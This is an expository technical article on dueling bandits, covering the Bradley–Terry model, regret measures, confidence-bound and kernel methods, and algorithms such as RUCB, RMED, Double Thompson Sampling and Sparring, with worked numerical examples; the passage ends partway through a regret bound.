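# Optimisation from pairwise preferences: confidence-bound and game-based algorithms

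## The problem: finding the best option when only comparisons are seen

Optimisation from pairwise preferences is the task of finding the best option in a set using only comparisons between pairs. A learner, in practice a computer program, shows two options to a judge, usually a person, who picks one. The judge does not score the options or say how much better the chosen one is, and might pick differently on another day. From many such answers, the learner has to find the option the judge likes best while showing poor options as seldom as possible.

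The problem arises wherever people can compare options more reliably than they can grade them. In web search, clicks can show which of two result lists a user prefers, but not how good either list is. Rankings of video-game players are based on who beat whom. Developers of language models show people two replies to the same prompt, ask which is better and train the model on the answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers call the general problem *dueling bandits* or *preference-based bandits*. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) treats the two names as synonyms. In the classical bandit problem, named after the slot machine, a gambler pulls one of several machines at a time, sees the payout, and has to divide the pulls between machines that have paid well and machines that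 might pay better. In the dueling version, the gambler faces the same trade-off but sees only which of two machines did better.

### The duel and the hidden utility

A single query is called a *duel*. In round t, the learner shows the judge options x and x' and receives an answer y, which is 1 if the judge prefers x and 0 if the judge prefers x'. A run consists of T duels, and T is called the *horizon*.

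Most algorithms for large sets of options assume that a hidden score lies behind the answers. Every option x has a *utility* f(x), and the chance that one option beats another depends only on the difference between their utilities:

P(x beats x') = s(f(x) − f(x')), with s(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a)).

This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, named after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on paired comparisons. The function s is the *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at a = 0. Two equally good options are therefore equally likely to be preferred, and an option with much higher utility is almost certain to be preferred.

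Take three options with utilities A = 1, B = 0.5 and C = −1. The gap between A and B is 0.5, so A beats B with probability s(0.5) = 0.622. Similarly, A beats C with probability s(2) = 0.881, and B beats C with probability s(1.5) = 0.818. In the Bradley–Terry model the logarithm of the odds equals the utility gap, and gaps add up, so 0.5 from A to B plus 1.5 from B to C makes 2 from A to C. A learner that has compared A with B and B with C can therefore predict the result of A against C without holding that duel. For 100 options the model has 99 independent utility gaps, while a table of win probabilities has 4,950 separate entries.

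An option that beats every other option with probability above one half is a *Condorcet winner*. Under Bradley–Terry, the option with the highest utility is the Condorcet winner unless another option ties with it. If preferences don't come from a utility, there may be no Condorcet winner. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) gives the example of the web-search dataset MSLR-WEB10k, in which no option beats all the others. Preferences can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The goal then has to change from finding a single best option to finding a random mixture of options, called the von Neumann winner.

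### What a bad duel costs

The usual yardstick for a learner is *regret*, the total loss from showing options other than the best one. Write x* for the best option. Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause (2024), in *Bandits with Preference Feedback*, use the standard definition of *dueling regret*, which adds up the following quantity over all T rounds:

[P(x* beats x) + P(x* beats x') − 1] / 2.

The regret from one duel is the average, over the two options shown, of how far the best option's chance of beating them exceeds one half. If the learner shows B and C from the example, the regret is (0.622 + 0.881 − 1) / 2 = 0.252. If it shows A twice, both probabilities equal one half and the regret is zero. Algorithm designers aim for total regret that grows more slowly than the number of duels, T, because the average regret per duel then falls to zero.

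A second definition works on the utilities directly and charges f(x*) − [f(x) + f(x')] / 2 per round. *Weak regret* charges only for the better of the two options, f(x*) − max{f(x), f(x')}. The three measures give these costs in the example:

| Duel | Chance that the first option wins | Dueling regret | Utility regret | Weak regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 0.622 | 0.061 | 0.25 | 0 |
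| A, C | 0.881 | 0.190 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B, B | 0.500 | 0.122 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B, C | 0.818 | 0.252 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| C, C | 0.500 | 0.381 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Dueling regret and utility regret differ in the table but rise and fall together because of the shape of the sigmoid. The slope of s is never more than 1/4, so an option that falls short of the best by a gap Δ loses at most Δ/4 in probability. The curve also flattens as Δ grows, so the ratio of lost probability to lost utility is smallest at the largest gap. In the example that gap is 2, which gives a ratio of 0.381 / 2 = 0.190. The dueling regret of every duel, and so of any sum of duels, is therefore between 0.190 and 0.25 times the utility regret. Saha (2021), in *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits*, proves a looser version for utilities between 0 and 1, with constants 1/(4e), about 0.09, and 1/2. Either version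 implies that if one regret grows like √T, so does the other.

The constants depend on the range of the utilities. With a largest gap of 10, the lower ratio drops to 0.05, because dueling regret cannot exceed one half per round while utility regret has no fixed limit. The equivalence therefore holds for rates of growth, but it is a poor guide to the size of actual losses when some options are far worse than the best.

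Weak regret suits cases where the judge can take the better option and ignore the other, as a diner does with two restaurant suggestions. Chen and Frazier (2017), in *Dueling Bandits With Weak Regret*, also study an all-or-nothing form, in which regret is 1 if the best option is missing from the duel and 0 if it is present. In their strong version, regret is 1 unless the best option fills both places. Weak regret is easier to keep low, because a learner that has found A can keep testing it against B and C without adding regret. As Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, weak regret never exceeds the average version, so a guarantee for utility regret also covers weak regret.

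### What a duel can and cannot reveal

Adding 100 to every utility in the example, so that A = 101, B = 100.5 and C = 99, leaves all three win probabilities unchanged, so no number of duels could distinguish the two sets of utilities. Comparisons therefore identify f only up to an added constant, which does not affect which option is best. Pásztor and colleagues fix the constant by a convention on the function class. Duels can reveal the scale of the utilities, however, because doubling them all would raise A's chance of beating B from 0.622 to 0.731.

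A duel between an option and itself reveals nothing, because each answer has probability one half whatever f is. If the option is the best one, the duel also has zero dueling regret, and in the table A against A is the only such duel. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe choosing the same option twice as full commitment, since the learner stops gathering information and relies entirely on one option. To learn anything, the learner must compare two different options, which incurs regret if the best option is unique. In the example, the informative duel with the least regret is A against B, at 0.061.

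The learner must therefore move towards comparing the best option with itself, but not too early. If it settles on B against B after a few lucky wins, it will incur regret of 0.122 in every remaining round and receive no evidence of its mistake.

### Optimism when the learner shows one option

Most algorithms for duels adapt an idea called *optimism* from ordinary bandits, where the learner shows one option per round and sees a noisy score. The learner computes a *confidence set*, which contains all the utilities compatible with the data so far at a chosen error level. The highest value that the set allows for f(x) is the *upper confidence bound*, UCB(x), and the lowest is the *lower confidence bound*, LCB(x). The learner then shows the option with the highest UCB.

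Suppose that, after a few scores, the learner estimates A at 0.8 give or take 0.3, B at 0.6 give or take 0.7, and C at −0.9 give or take 0.4. The upper bounds are 1.1, 1.3 and −0.5, so the learner shows B, which has little data so far and might be excellent. If the new scores are good, the learner has found a good option, but if they are poor, B's upper bound falls below A's and the learner shows A instead. The learner does not show C again, because even C's upper bound is below the estimates for A and B.

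Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, analyse a rule of this kind, GP-UCB, for options in a continuous space. The rule picks the x that maximises μ(x) + √β·σ(x), where μ(x) is the current estimate, σ(x) measures the uncertainty about it, and β sets how cautious the confidence set is. The core of their proof takes three steps, which hold whenever the true f lies in the confidence set:

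1. The best option's true value is at most its upper bound: f(x*) ≤ UCB(x*).
2. The learner chose the option x with the highest upper bound, so UCB(x*) ≤ UCB(x).
3. The true value of the chosen option is at least its lower bound: f(x) ≥ LCB(x).

Together these give f(x*) − f(x) ≤ UCB(x) − LCB(x) = 2√β·σ(x), so the regret of a round is at most the width of the confidence interval at the chosen option. If a round's regret is large, the learner must have been very uncertain about the option it picked, and the score it receives in that round reduces that uncertainty.

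### Why duels need a new rule

This argument fails for duels in two places, and the first is the choice of a pair. The learner has to choose the two options together, so that both are good and comparing them is still informative. Suppose it instead treated each pair as a single option, whose payoff is the chance that the first member wins, and applied optimism as before. It would find the pair with the highest payoff, which in the example is (A, C), at 0.881, the best option against the worst. It would then keep showing that pair, losing 0.190 per duel, or about 190 over 1,000 duels, without ever improving. Saha raises this objection to using any standard bandit method unchanged. Choosing each option separately by its own upper bound also fails, because both choices would usually be the same option and the duel would reveal nothing.

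The three-step proof also fails with duels because the learner does not know the best option, x*. The original argument did not need x*, because the chosen option's upper bound was automatically above f(x*). With duels, the learner's bounds apply to differences. After thousands of duels between B and C, it knows f(B) − f(C) very precisely, but its regret depends on f(A) − f(B) and f(A) − f(C), and those duels do not bound either difference. Every algorithm for duels therefore needs a substitute for the unknown best option.

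Algorithms for this problem commonly keep a set of *plausible maximisers*, which contains each option x whose upper bound on P(x beats x') is at least one half for every rival x'. An option leaves the set once the bounds show that some rival beats it more than half the time. As long as the confidence bounds hold, the best option stays in the set. The set may still hold many options, so the learner also needs a rule for choosing which two of them to compare.

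### Estimating utilities from duels

With noisy scores the learner could fit f by least squares. Duels supply only zeros and ones, so the standard tool is *maximum likelihood*: choose the f that would have made the observed answers most probable. In practice the learner minimises the negative logarithm of that probability,

L(f) = −Σ [ y·log s(f(x) − f(x')) + (1 − y)·log(1 − s(f(x) − f(x'))) ] + (λ/2)·‖f‖²,

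where the sum runs over all past duels. The last term penalises large or jagged functions, with λ controlling the strength of the penalty.

If A has won 62 of 100 duels with B, the estimate of f(A) − f(B) without the penalty is log(62/38) = 0.49, close to the true 0.5. If A had won five duels out of five, the estimate would be infinite, which is one reason the algorithms add the penalty or restrict f to a bounded class.

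Ben Yahmed and colleagues use the same loss to build a confidence set, which contains every function in their class whose loss is within a threshold β of the minimum. In the example with 62 wins, a gap of 0.8 raises the loss by 1.1 and a gap of 2 raises it by 22.3, so a threshold of 3 would keep the first value and discard the second. Real thresholds also grow with the size of the function class. The uncertainty about a pair is the largest difference in f(x) − f(x') between any two functions in the set, which is zero when an option is compared with itself. Pásztor and colleagues instead place an interval around each pair's estimated win probability and prove that, with high probability, all of the intervals contain the true probabilities in all rounds at once. Either construction can give upper and lower bounds for a duel.

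### Kernels and information gain

If the options form a continuous space, such as all settings of a machine, the learner can try only a tiny share of them and has to generalise from each duel to similar options. A *kernel* is a function k(x, x') that measures this similarity, and it is large when x and x' should have similar utilities. Three kernels are common in the literature. The linear kernel, the inner product of x and x', describes utilities that are weighted sums of d features. The squared-exponential kernel, exp(−‖x − x'‖² / 2l²) with a length scale l, describes very smooth functions. The Matérn family has a smoothness parameter ν, and small values allow rougher functions.

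Each kernel generates a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, and a norm ‖f‖ that is larger for functions that vary more sharply. The standard assumption is that the learner knows the kernel and that ‖f‖ ≤ B for a constant B. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, call this assumption very general, because for common kernels such functions can approximate almost any continuous function. The bound is still a restriction, because when kernel values are at most 1, every utility must lie between −B and B. The minimisation over an infinite space of functions is also manageable. The best-fitting f is always a weighted sum of kernel functions centred on the options in past duels, so the learner only has to find a finite list of weights.

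Duels inform the learner about differences, so Pásztor and colleagues build a kernel for pairs, the *dueling kernel*:

k_D((x₁, x₁'), (x₂, x₂')) = k(x₁, x₂) + k(x₁', x₂') − k(x₁, x₂') − k(x₁', x₂).

The kernel k_D turns learning from duels into learning one function, h(x, x') = f(x) − f(x'), from yes-or-no answers, and the norm of h equals the norm of f. The uncertainty σ(x, x') about a pair starts at the square root of k_D of the pair with itself, which is √(k(x, x) + k(x', x') − 2k(x, x')), and shrinks as the learner holds duels on related pairs. This starting value is small for similar options and zero for identical ones. Since σ depends only on which pairs are chosen and not on the answers, a learner can plan a batch of informative duels before it sees any replies.

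The remaining question is how quickly the uncertainty shrinks. Srinivas and colleagues measure this by the *maximum information gain*, γ_T, the largest amount that T noisy observations could reveal about f. For observations with noise variance v it is the maximum, over all choices of T query points, of

½ log det(I + K/v),

where K is the table of kernel values between the points. Take v = 1 and kernel values of 1 on the diagonal. Two queries at the same point give ½ log 3 = 0.55, and two at unrelated points give ½ log 4 = 0.69, because the second query at the same point partly repeats the first. If γ_T grows slowly, the function soon runs out of surprises. Srinivas and colleagues show that the squared uncertainties at the points the learner picks add up to at most a constant times γ_T. Combining this with the bound of 2√β·σ on each round's regret gives a total regret of order √(T·β·γ_T).

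The same quantity appears in the guarantees for duels, with the dueling kernel in place of k. T duels involve at most 2T options, so the growth rates carry over up to constants. The rates themselves have improved since the first proofs:

| Kernel | Upper bound on γ_T from Srinivas and colleagues | Best rate now known |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, d features | d log T | d log T |
| Squared exponential | (log T)^(d+1) | (log T)^(d+1) / (log log T)^d |
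| Matérn | T^(d(d+1)/(2ν+d(d+1))) · log T | T^(d/(2ν+d)) |

Most papers on duels take their Matérn rate from *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny, 2020), which narrowed a large gap between the upper and lower bounds to logarithmic factors. In *Maximum effective dimension and information gain*, Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov (2026) object that this analysis assumes the kernel's eigenfunctions are uniformly bounded, which to their knowledge nobody has verified for the Matérn or squared-exponential kernel. They prove the rates in the right-hand column for both kernels without this assumption and show that the rates cannot be improved by more than constant factors, so the regret bounds that rely on the 2020 rate still hold.

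These exponents determine whether some regret bounds improve on the trivial one, which is linear in T. When f is an arbitrary function of bounded norm, the proof for GP-UCB requires a β that grows with γ_T, and the regret bound becomes γ_T·√T, up to logarithms, instead of √(γ_T·T). For a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5 in two dimensions, the 2009 rate for γ_T has exponent 6/11, so the bound grows like T^1.05, which is worse than trivial. The sharp rate has exponent 2/7 and lowers the bound to T^0.79. In six dimensions even the sharp exponent is 6/11, so γ_T·√T is again worse than trivial, while √(γ_T·T) would still give T^0.77. Kayal and colleagues give this failure on rougher kernels as a main reason for seeking the smaller √(γ_T·T) bound for duels.

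### The price of one-sided duels

The sigmoid adds a last constant. The learner observes win frequencies but wants to know utility gaps, and to translate an error in probability into an error in utility it has to divide by the slope of the sigmoid. The *curvature constant* κ is the worst case of that division, the largest value of 1/s'(f(x) − f(x')) over all possible duels, where s' is the slope. For a utility gap a the inverse slope equals e^a + 2 + e^(−a). Two equally good options give 4. The largest gap in the example, 2 between A and C, gives 9.5. If utilities range from −5 to 5, the largest gap is 10 and κ is about 22,000. In general κ grows roughly as e^(2S) for utilities between −S and S. (Saha's paper uses the same letter for the smallest slope, the inverse of this quantity.)

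When the gap is 10, the weaker option wins about once in 22,000 duels, so 10,000 duels would probably include no upsets. A learner could identify the better option almost at once, but a run without upsets would provide very little evidence about whether the gap is 10, 12 or 15.

Proofs that use the worst slope everywhere multiply the regret bound by κ or even κ², which makes the bound enormous for any realistic number of duels. Such bounds probably overstate the regret of good algorithms. A successful learner shows pairs of nearly equal, nearly best options, and for those pairs the inverse slope is close to 4. Kayal and colleagues' method therefore steers the duels towards closely matched options. GINOP and SI-CDB, two algorithms for more general reward models, confine κ to a part of the bound whose share shrinks as T grows.

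## Relative Upper Confidence Bound: a table of wins for a small set of options

With a small set of options, a learner can count how often each option has beaten each of the others, without needing a utility, a kernel or a curvature constant. Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2014) turned this idea into an algorithm, RUCB, in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*. They applied it to web search, where the options are K formulas for ranking documents. A duel merges the results of two formulas into one list, and the user's clicks indicate which formula did better. RUCB assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists, so the other options may beat each other in cycles. The learner does not have to fix the horizon in advance.

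### One round of RUCB

In round t the algorithm takes five steps.

1. It computes an upper bound on the chance that i beats j, for every pair: UCB(i beats j) = w/N + √(α ln t / N). Here N is the number of duels between i and j so far, w is the number that i won, and α is a constant above one half that sets the width of the bounds. If the pair has never met, both terms count as 1. For an option against itself the bound is exactly one half.
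2. It collects the plausible maximisers, the options whose upper bound is at least one half against every rival.
3. It draws a *champion* at random from this set. If the set ever shrinks to a single option, that option becomes the favourite, and it receives half of all later draws for as long as it stays in the set.
4. It picks as *challenger* the option with the highest upper bound against the champion. (The same rule returns as the Follower's move in a later algorithm, MaxMinLCB.)
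5. It holds the duel and adds the result to the table of wins.

An option enters the set of potential champions based on optimistic estimates of its own chances, while the challenger rule uses optimistic estimates of its rivals' chances against it. *Dueling Bandits for Online Ranker Evaluation* (Zoghi, 2017) compares this to home advantage in sport. An option must win all its home games to become champion, and all its away games as well before it can face itself.

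### Three rounds by hand

Take the options A, B and C from the previous section, with the same win probabilities. Suppose that 100 duels have taken place, that there is no favourite yet, and that α is 0.51, the value Zoghi and colleagues used in their experiments. In round 101 the wins and upper bounds are:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 36 of 60, bound 0.798 | 14 of 16, bound 1.259 |
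| B | 24 of 60, bound 0.598 | 0.5 | 19 of 24, bound 1.105 |
| C | 2 of 16, bound 0.509 | 5 of 24, bound 0.521 | 0.5 |

Every bound is at least one half, so all three options are plausible maximisers, though C only just qualifies. Suppose the draw makes C the champion. A has the highest bound against C, at 1.259, so it becomes the challenger, and it wins the comparison.

In round 102, C has won 2 of 17 duels with A and its bound against A has dropped to 0.490, so it leaves the set. The champion is now drawn at random from A and B. If it is A, the bounds against it are 0.598 for B, 0.490 for C and 0.5 for A itself, so the challenger is B. If it is B, the challenger is A. The algorithm compares A with B in either case.

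C can return because the ln t term keeps growing. If A and C aren't compared again, C's bound returns to one half in round 131.

Suppose that by round 1,001 A has won 155 of 250 duels with B and 22 of 25 with C. The bounds against A are then 0.499 for B and 0.495 for C. Both are below 0.5, so neither is a plausible maximiser any longer and A is the champion. A is also the challenger, because its bound against itself is 0.5. A duels itself at zero regret until round 1,164, when B's bound reaches 0.5 again and the algorithm holds another duel between A and B. These checks continue for ever but become rarer, which is why the total regret grows only with the logarithm of T.

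### How the candidate set replaces the unknown best option

Duels are difficult because the learner's bounds do not directly involve the best option, x*. RUCB overcomes this with an argument similar to the one for ordinary optimism. Let Δ_i be the amount by which the chance that x* beats i exceeds one half. In the example, Δ_B is 0.122 and Δ_C is 0.381. Suppose all the bounds hold and the algorithm has just matched a champion i, which is not the best option, with a challenger j.

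Because i is a plausible maximiser, its upper bound against j is at least ½. Because j has the highest upper bound against i, that bound is at least as high as the best option's, which is at least ½ + Δ_i. The lower bound on i beating j is therefore at most ½ − Δ_i, so the confidence interval for the pair is at least Δ_i wide. Its width after N duels is 2√(α ln t / N), so N is at most about 4α ln t / Δ_i². A similar argument with Δ_j covers duels in which the best option is the champion. The algorithm does not have to identify the best option, x*, as long as x* is among the possible challengers.

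In a run of a million duels with α = 0.51, the limit is about 1,900 duels for A and B and about 190 for A and C.

Adding up these limits over all K(K − 1)/2 pairs gives a regret of order K² log T. Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013) proved a bound of this order for a version of RUCB without the favourite, in a preprint with the same title. Adding the favourite reduces the K² factor to K. Once the best option has faced itself, it becomes the favourite and remains so as long as the bounds hold. It is then the champion at least half the time, so duels between two other options cannot greatly outnumber duels that include it, and only K − 1 pairs include it. The favourite seems to matter more for the proof than in practice. Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015) ran both versions in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* and found that they performed similarly.

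### The regret bound

For α above 1, the expected dueling regret after T rounds is at most

C₀ + Σ 2α(Δ_j + 4Δ_max) / Δ_j² · ln T,

where the sum runs over the K − 1 losing options, Δ_max is the largest gap, and C₀ does not depend on T. For α above one half, a bound with the same logarithmic term holds with high probability.

The gaps enter squared because distinguishing a fair coin from one that lands heads with probability ½ + Δ takes about 1/Δ² tosses. If all the gaps equal Δ, the sum is 10α(K − 1)/Δ · ln T. This matches, up to a constant, a lower bound of order K log T that Yue and co-authors proved in 2012 for such problems. The upper bound is weaker when the gaps differ widely, because a near-tie with the best option takes many duels to resolve and the proof allows for further duels alongside them, each with the largest possible regret, Δ_max.

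The constant C₀ can be the larger part. It contains a sum over all pairs, so it grows at least as fast as K². K can easily be in the thousands, while log T would stay below 1,000 even if a computer ran ten billion duels a second for the lifetime of the universe. Zoghi counts this quadratic growth among RUCB's main flaws, and a successor, mergeRUCB, removes the K² term.

Zoghi and colleagues compared RUCB with Condorcet SAVAGE, which duels random pairs and discards an option once it has clearly lost to another. In simulations with 16, 32 and 64 ranking formulas and up to 4.5 million duels, RUCB's average regret was less than half of SAVAGE's, and its worst run did better than SAVAGE's best.

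### The lower bound and RMED

Komiyama and colleagues worked out exactly how much regret is unavoidable. To rule out option i, a learner has to compare it with some option j that beats it. This takes about log T / d(p, ½) duels, where p is i's chance of beating j and d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how quickly data can distinguish two probabilities. Each duel adds (Δ_i + Δ_j)/2 to the regret. The least regret needed to rule out i is therefore the smallest product of the number of duels and the regret per duel, taken over every j that beats i. The lower bound is the sum of these minimums over all losing options. For large T, it applies to any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T on all problems with a Condorcet winner.

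In the example with A, B and C, the lower bound is about 2.6 ln T, of which 2.0 ln T is for ruling out B. RUCB's guarantee with α = 0.51 has a leading term of about 125 ln T. This 48-fold difference arises partly because the proof is loose and partly because RUCB makes unnecessary comparisons.

Komiyama and colleagues' own algorithm, *Relative Minimum Empirical Divergence* (RMED), replaces the separate bound for each pair with a single score for each option. For every rival that has won at least half of its duels against the option, the score adds the number of duels multiplied by the divergence of the option's win rate from one half. An option remains a candidate while its score is within about log t of the lowest score. Several moderately bad records can therefore rule out an option together, whereas RUCB rules one out only when a single record is conclusive on its own. The simplest version,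 RMED1, usually compares each candidate with the current leader.

Comparing an option with an opponent other than the leader can rule it out with less regret. In one of the test problems, the best option beats three others with probability 0.6, and those three beat each other in a cycle with probability 0.9. Ruling out one of the three by comparing it with the option that beats it nine times in ten incurs about a ninth as much regret as comparing it with the best option. A version called RMED2FH uses a short initial phase to estimate which opponent would rule out each option with the least regret. It was the first algorithm for duels whose regret matches the lower bound, constant included, as T grows. On real data the refinement made little difference. RMED1 had less than half of RUCB's regret on every dataset except the artificial cycle, and it also beat RMED2FH on all of those. RMED2FH's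 optimality applies only to the log T term, and RMED's bound has an additive term slightly larger than K².

### Double Thompson Sampling

RUCB is slow to pair an option with itself. *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016) instead chooses both options by random draws. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, keeps a probability distribution over each unknown quantity, draws one value from each, and acts as if the drawn values were true. Here, the unknown quantities are the win probabilities. After w wins and l losses, the distribution for a pair is Beta(w + 1, l + 1), which peaks at the observed win rate and narrows as duels accumulate.

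Double Thompson Sampling first draws a win probability for every pair and selects as champion the option that beats the most rivals in the draw. It then makes a fresh draw for each other option against the champion, assigns the champion a value of one half, and picks the option with the highest value. In round 102 of the example, with A as champion, B's draw exceeds one half only about 6% of the time, so the algorithm would compare A with itself in about 94% of such rounds, whereas RUCB always compares A with B again.

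The algorithm still uses confidence bounds alongside its random draws. Wu and Liu describe a case where the winner beats every rival with probability 0.501 and a second option beats everyone except the winner with certainty. If the algorithm only counted victories in the draws, it would keep choosing the second option for a long time. It therefore uses RUCB's upper bounds to remove unlikely winners before it counts, and lower bounds to exclude challengers that have already clearly beaten the champion. Wu and Liu prove regret of order K log T + K² log log T when there is a Condorcet winner. Without one, the method aims for a *Copeland winner*, an option that beats the largest number of others, and the proved regret is of order K² log T.

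### Finding the winner with a knockout tree

The more recent *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (Wang and Ding, 2026) separates finding the best option from using it. It starts with an arbitrary option as provisional champion and divides the rest into blocks of one, two, four and so on. The options in each block play a knockout tournament, and the winner plays the champion. Each match repeats a duel until the win rate is clearly different from one half. Eight options take seven matches, and K options take K − 1, compared with K(K − 1)/2 possible pairs. The best option only has to win its own matches, so cycles among the others do not affect whether it wins.

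The next step depends on the kind of regret. Wang and Ding use the all-or-nothing versions of strong and weak regret. For strong regret, the learner shows the tournament winner against itself for the rest of the run. If the learner knows the horizon, the bound is of order (K/Δ²)·(log T + log(1/Δ)), with no K² term. For weak regret, the learner keeps the champion in every screening duel and tests all the others against it, with a stricter error level on each pass. Once the champion is the best option, these duels add no weak regret, so the total stays below a constant of order (K/Δ²)·log(1/Δ) however long the run. An earlier method by Saad and co-authors already had weak regret linear in K. Wang and Ding's new result is that the same tournament can be used for both kinds of regret.

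The tournament's drawback is that its bound depends on Δ, here the smallest gap between any two options, including two losers. RUCB's bound depends only on gaps to the winner. In Wang and Ding's experiments with the winner's gap held at 0.30, identification took about 4.6 times as long each time Δ halved, and for Δ of 0.05 or less the first tournament did not finish within a million duels. A learner that knows a lower bound on the winner's gap can avoid this by capping the length of each match. The tournament also has a small chance of returning the wrong option, which the learner would then pair with itself for almost the whole run.

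### Very small budgets

All these guarantees concern long runs. *PARWiS* (Bhandari, 2026) studies budgets of 40, 60 and 80 duels for 20 options, which form 190 pairs. It dismisses RUCB as needing too many comparisons but does not test it. The arithmetic supports the dismissal. With α = 0.51, an option must lose nine duels in a row to the same rival before RUCB would exclude it in round 80, so few options could leave the set before the budget ran out.

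Bhandari did test Double Thompson Sampling, which found the best option in 20%, 7% and 27% of 30 simulated runs at the three budgets. PARWiS, an existing algorithm by Sheth and Rajkumar, found it in 47% at each. PARWiS assumes the Bradley–Terry model, builds a rough ranking from 19 duels, and then compares the pairs whose results would change the ranking most. On a set of jokes, Double Thompson Sampling matched PARWiS at 80 duels. On a set of films whose top options were almost tied, neither method exceeded 17%. These percentages are rough because each setting had only 30 runs, and PARWiS gained nothing from the extra duels. Still, the results suggest that a model linking the pairs helps most when duels are scarcest.

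### Many options, or no winner

RUCB stores each pair separately and learns nothing about one pair from another, so it cannot use the fact that two options are nearly identical. A machine with six dials of ten positions each has a million settings and about 500 billion pairs, and RUCB would have to rule out every setting through that setting's own duels. In a continuous space, the table would be infinite. Methods for such spaces replace the table with a kernel or another model of the utility.

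RUCB also assumes that a Condorcet winner exists. This is often reasonable, since Zoghi and colleagues found one in more than 97% of the subsets of their 64 ranking formulas, whatever the subset size. If three options beat each other in a cycle, however, enough duels would remove all three from the set of plausible maximisers. When that set is empty, RUCB draws the champion uniformly from all the options, and it would keep doing this without ever settling on the von Neumann winner.

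## Sparring and the von Neumann winner: two learners playing against each other

RUCB and its relatives were designed specifically for duels. The literature on ordinary bandits is larger and already includes algorithms for continuous spaces and for rewards that change without warning. In *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014) looked for ways to reuse those algorithms unchanged. They treated a duel as a contest between two players, where one chooses the left option, the other chooses the right, and each is rewarded when its option wins.

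### Three ways to reuse an ordinary bandit algorithm

Ailon and colleagues assume that every option x has a utility f(x) between 0 and 1 and that x beats x' with probability (1 + f(x) − f(x')) / 2, which is linear in the utility difference instead of sigmoid. If the left option stays fixed and the right player receives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the right player faces an ordinary bandit problem in which the option with the highest utility has the highest expected reward. But the left option also counts towards regret, so it has to improve as well. The paper's three methods differ in how they update it.

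*Doubler* divides the run into epochs of 2, 4, 8, ... duels. An ordinary bandit algorithm, restarted at the beginning of each epoch, chooses the right-hand option and receives a reward of 1 for each win. The left-hand option is drawn at random from the right-hand options of the previous epoch, so the bandit algorithm faces the same distribution of opponents throughout an epoch. Any bandit algorithm can be used, including one for a continuous space. If the bandit algorithm's regret grows like log T, Ailon and colleagues prove that Doubler's grows at most like log² T, because the restarted algorithm incurs logarithmic regret in every epoch and the number of epochs also grows like log T (a run of a million duels has 19). If the bandit algorithm's regret grows like √T, so does Doubler's, because the last few epochs contribute most of the total.

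*MultiSBM* is for small sets of options and runs one copy of a bandit algorithm for each option. The right option of one duel becomes the left option of the next. The copy belonging to the new left option picks its opponent and receives a reward of 1 if that opponent wins, so each copy always plays against the same option. Ailon and colleagues prove that, when the copies run a slightly more cautious version of standard UCB, the leading term of the regret is of order log T · Σ 1/Δ, where Δ is an option's utility gap to the best. This matches UCB's rate on the ordinary bandit problem, without the extra factor of K that one might expect from running K copies. The factor is avoided because, once the copies pick good opponents, the best option is usually on the left and its own copy receives most of the data.

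*Sparring* is the simplest of the three. One copy of a bandit algorithm chooses the left option and another chooses the right. The copy whose option wins receives 1 and the other receives 0. Ailon and colleagues could only conjecture that the regret is close to the combined regret of the two copies. Guarantees for algorithms like UCB assume that each option's average reward stays the same, but here it shifts whenever the other copy changes its choices, and the two copies might get stuck on poor options together. This did not happen in experiments with six options and up to 32,000 duels. Sparring had the lowest regret in all 16 settings, including some with the sigmoid and one with win rates from a real search engine. It was compared with Doubler, MultiSBM and two older tournament methods, but not with RUCB.

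### Two bandit regrets make one dueling regret

The difficulty disappears if both copies are algorithms for *adversarial bandits*, problems in which rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round. The best-known such algorithm, EXP3, picks options at random, favouring those with a higher estimated total reward. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gaillard, 2022) gives the proof for arbitrary preferences in a few lines of algebra.

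Suppose the left learner shows x and the right learner shows x'. If the left learner had shown some other option k, its chance of winning would have been higher by P(k beats x') − P(x beats x'). For the right learner the difference is P(k beats x) − P(x' beats x). The two subtracted terms add up to 1, so the learners' combined regret is

P(k beats x) + P(k beats x') − 1,

which is exactly twice the dueling regret measured against k. In the Bradley–Terry example with utilities A = 1, B = 0.5 and C = −1, take a duel between B and C. By not showing A, the learner with B gave up 0.063 and the learner with C gave up 0.440. The average is 0.252, the dueling regret of that pair.

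RUCB handles the unknown best option by keeping it among the possible challengers. Sparring doesn't need to identify it, because an adversarial bandit algorithm has low regret against every fixed option at once, including the best one. The argument doesn't use a utility, a sigmoid or a Condorcet winner. When both learners use EXP3, the regret is of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors.

When preferences are fixed, √T is much worse than the log T of RUCB. Saha and Gaillard get both rates from one algorithm, *Versatile-DB*, which runs Zimmert and Seldin's more refined adversarial method on each side. Each learner estimates the total loss of every option. Because it sees a result only for the option it showed, it divides that option's loss by the probability with which it chose it. If an option chosen with 10% probability loses, its estimated loss goes up by ten, which makes up on average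 for the nine rounds in ten when the learner shows something else. The learner then shifts probability towards options with low estimated losses, while a penalty term keeps every probability above zero.

For any sequence of preferences, however they change, the expected regret against the best fixed option is at most 4√(KT) + 1. If preferences are fixed and a Condorcet winner exists, the same algorithm with the same settings has a regret bound with leading term

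4 ln T · (1 + Σ 1/Δ_j),

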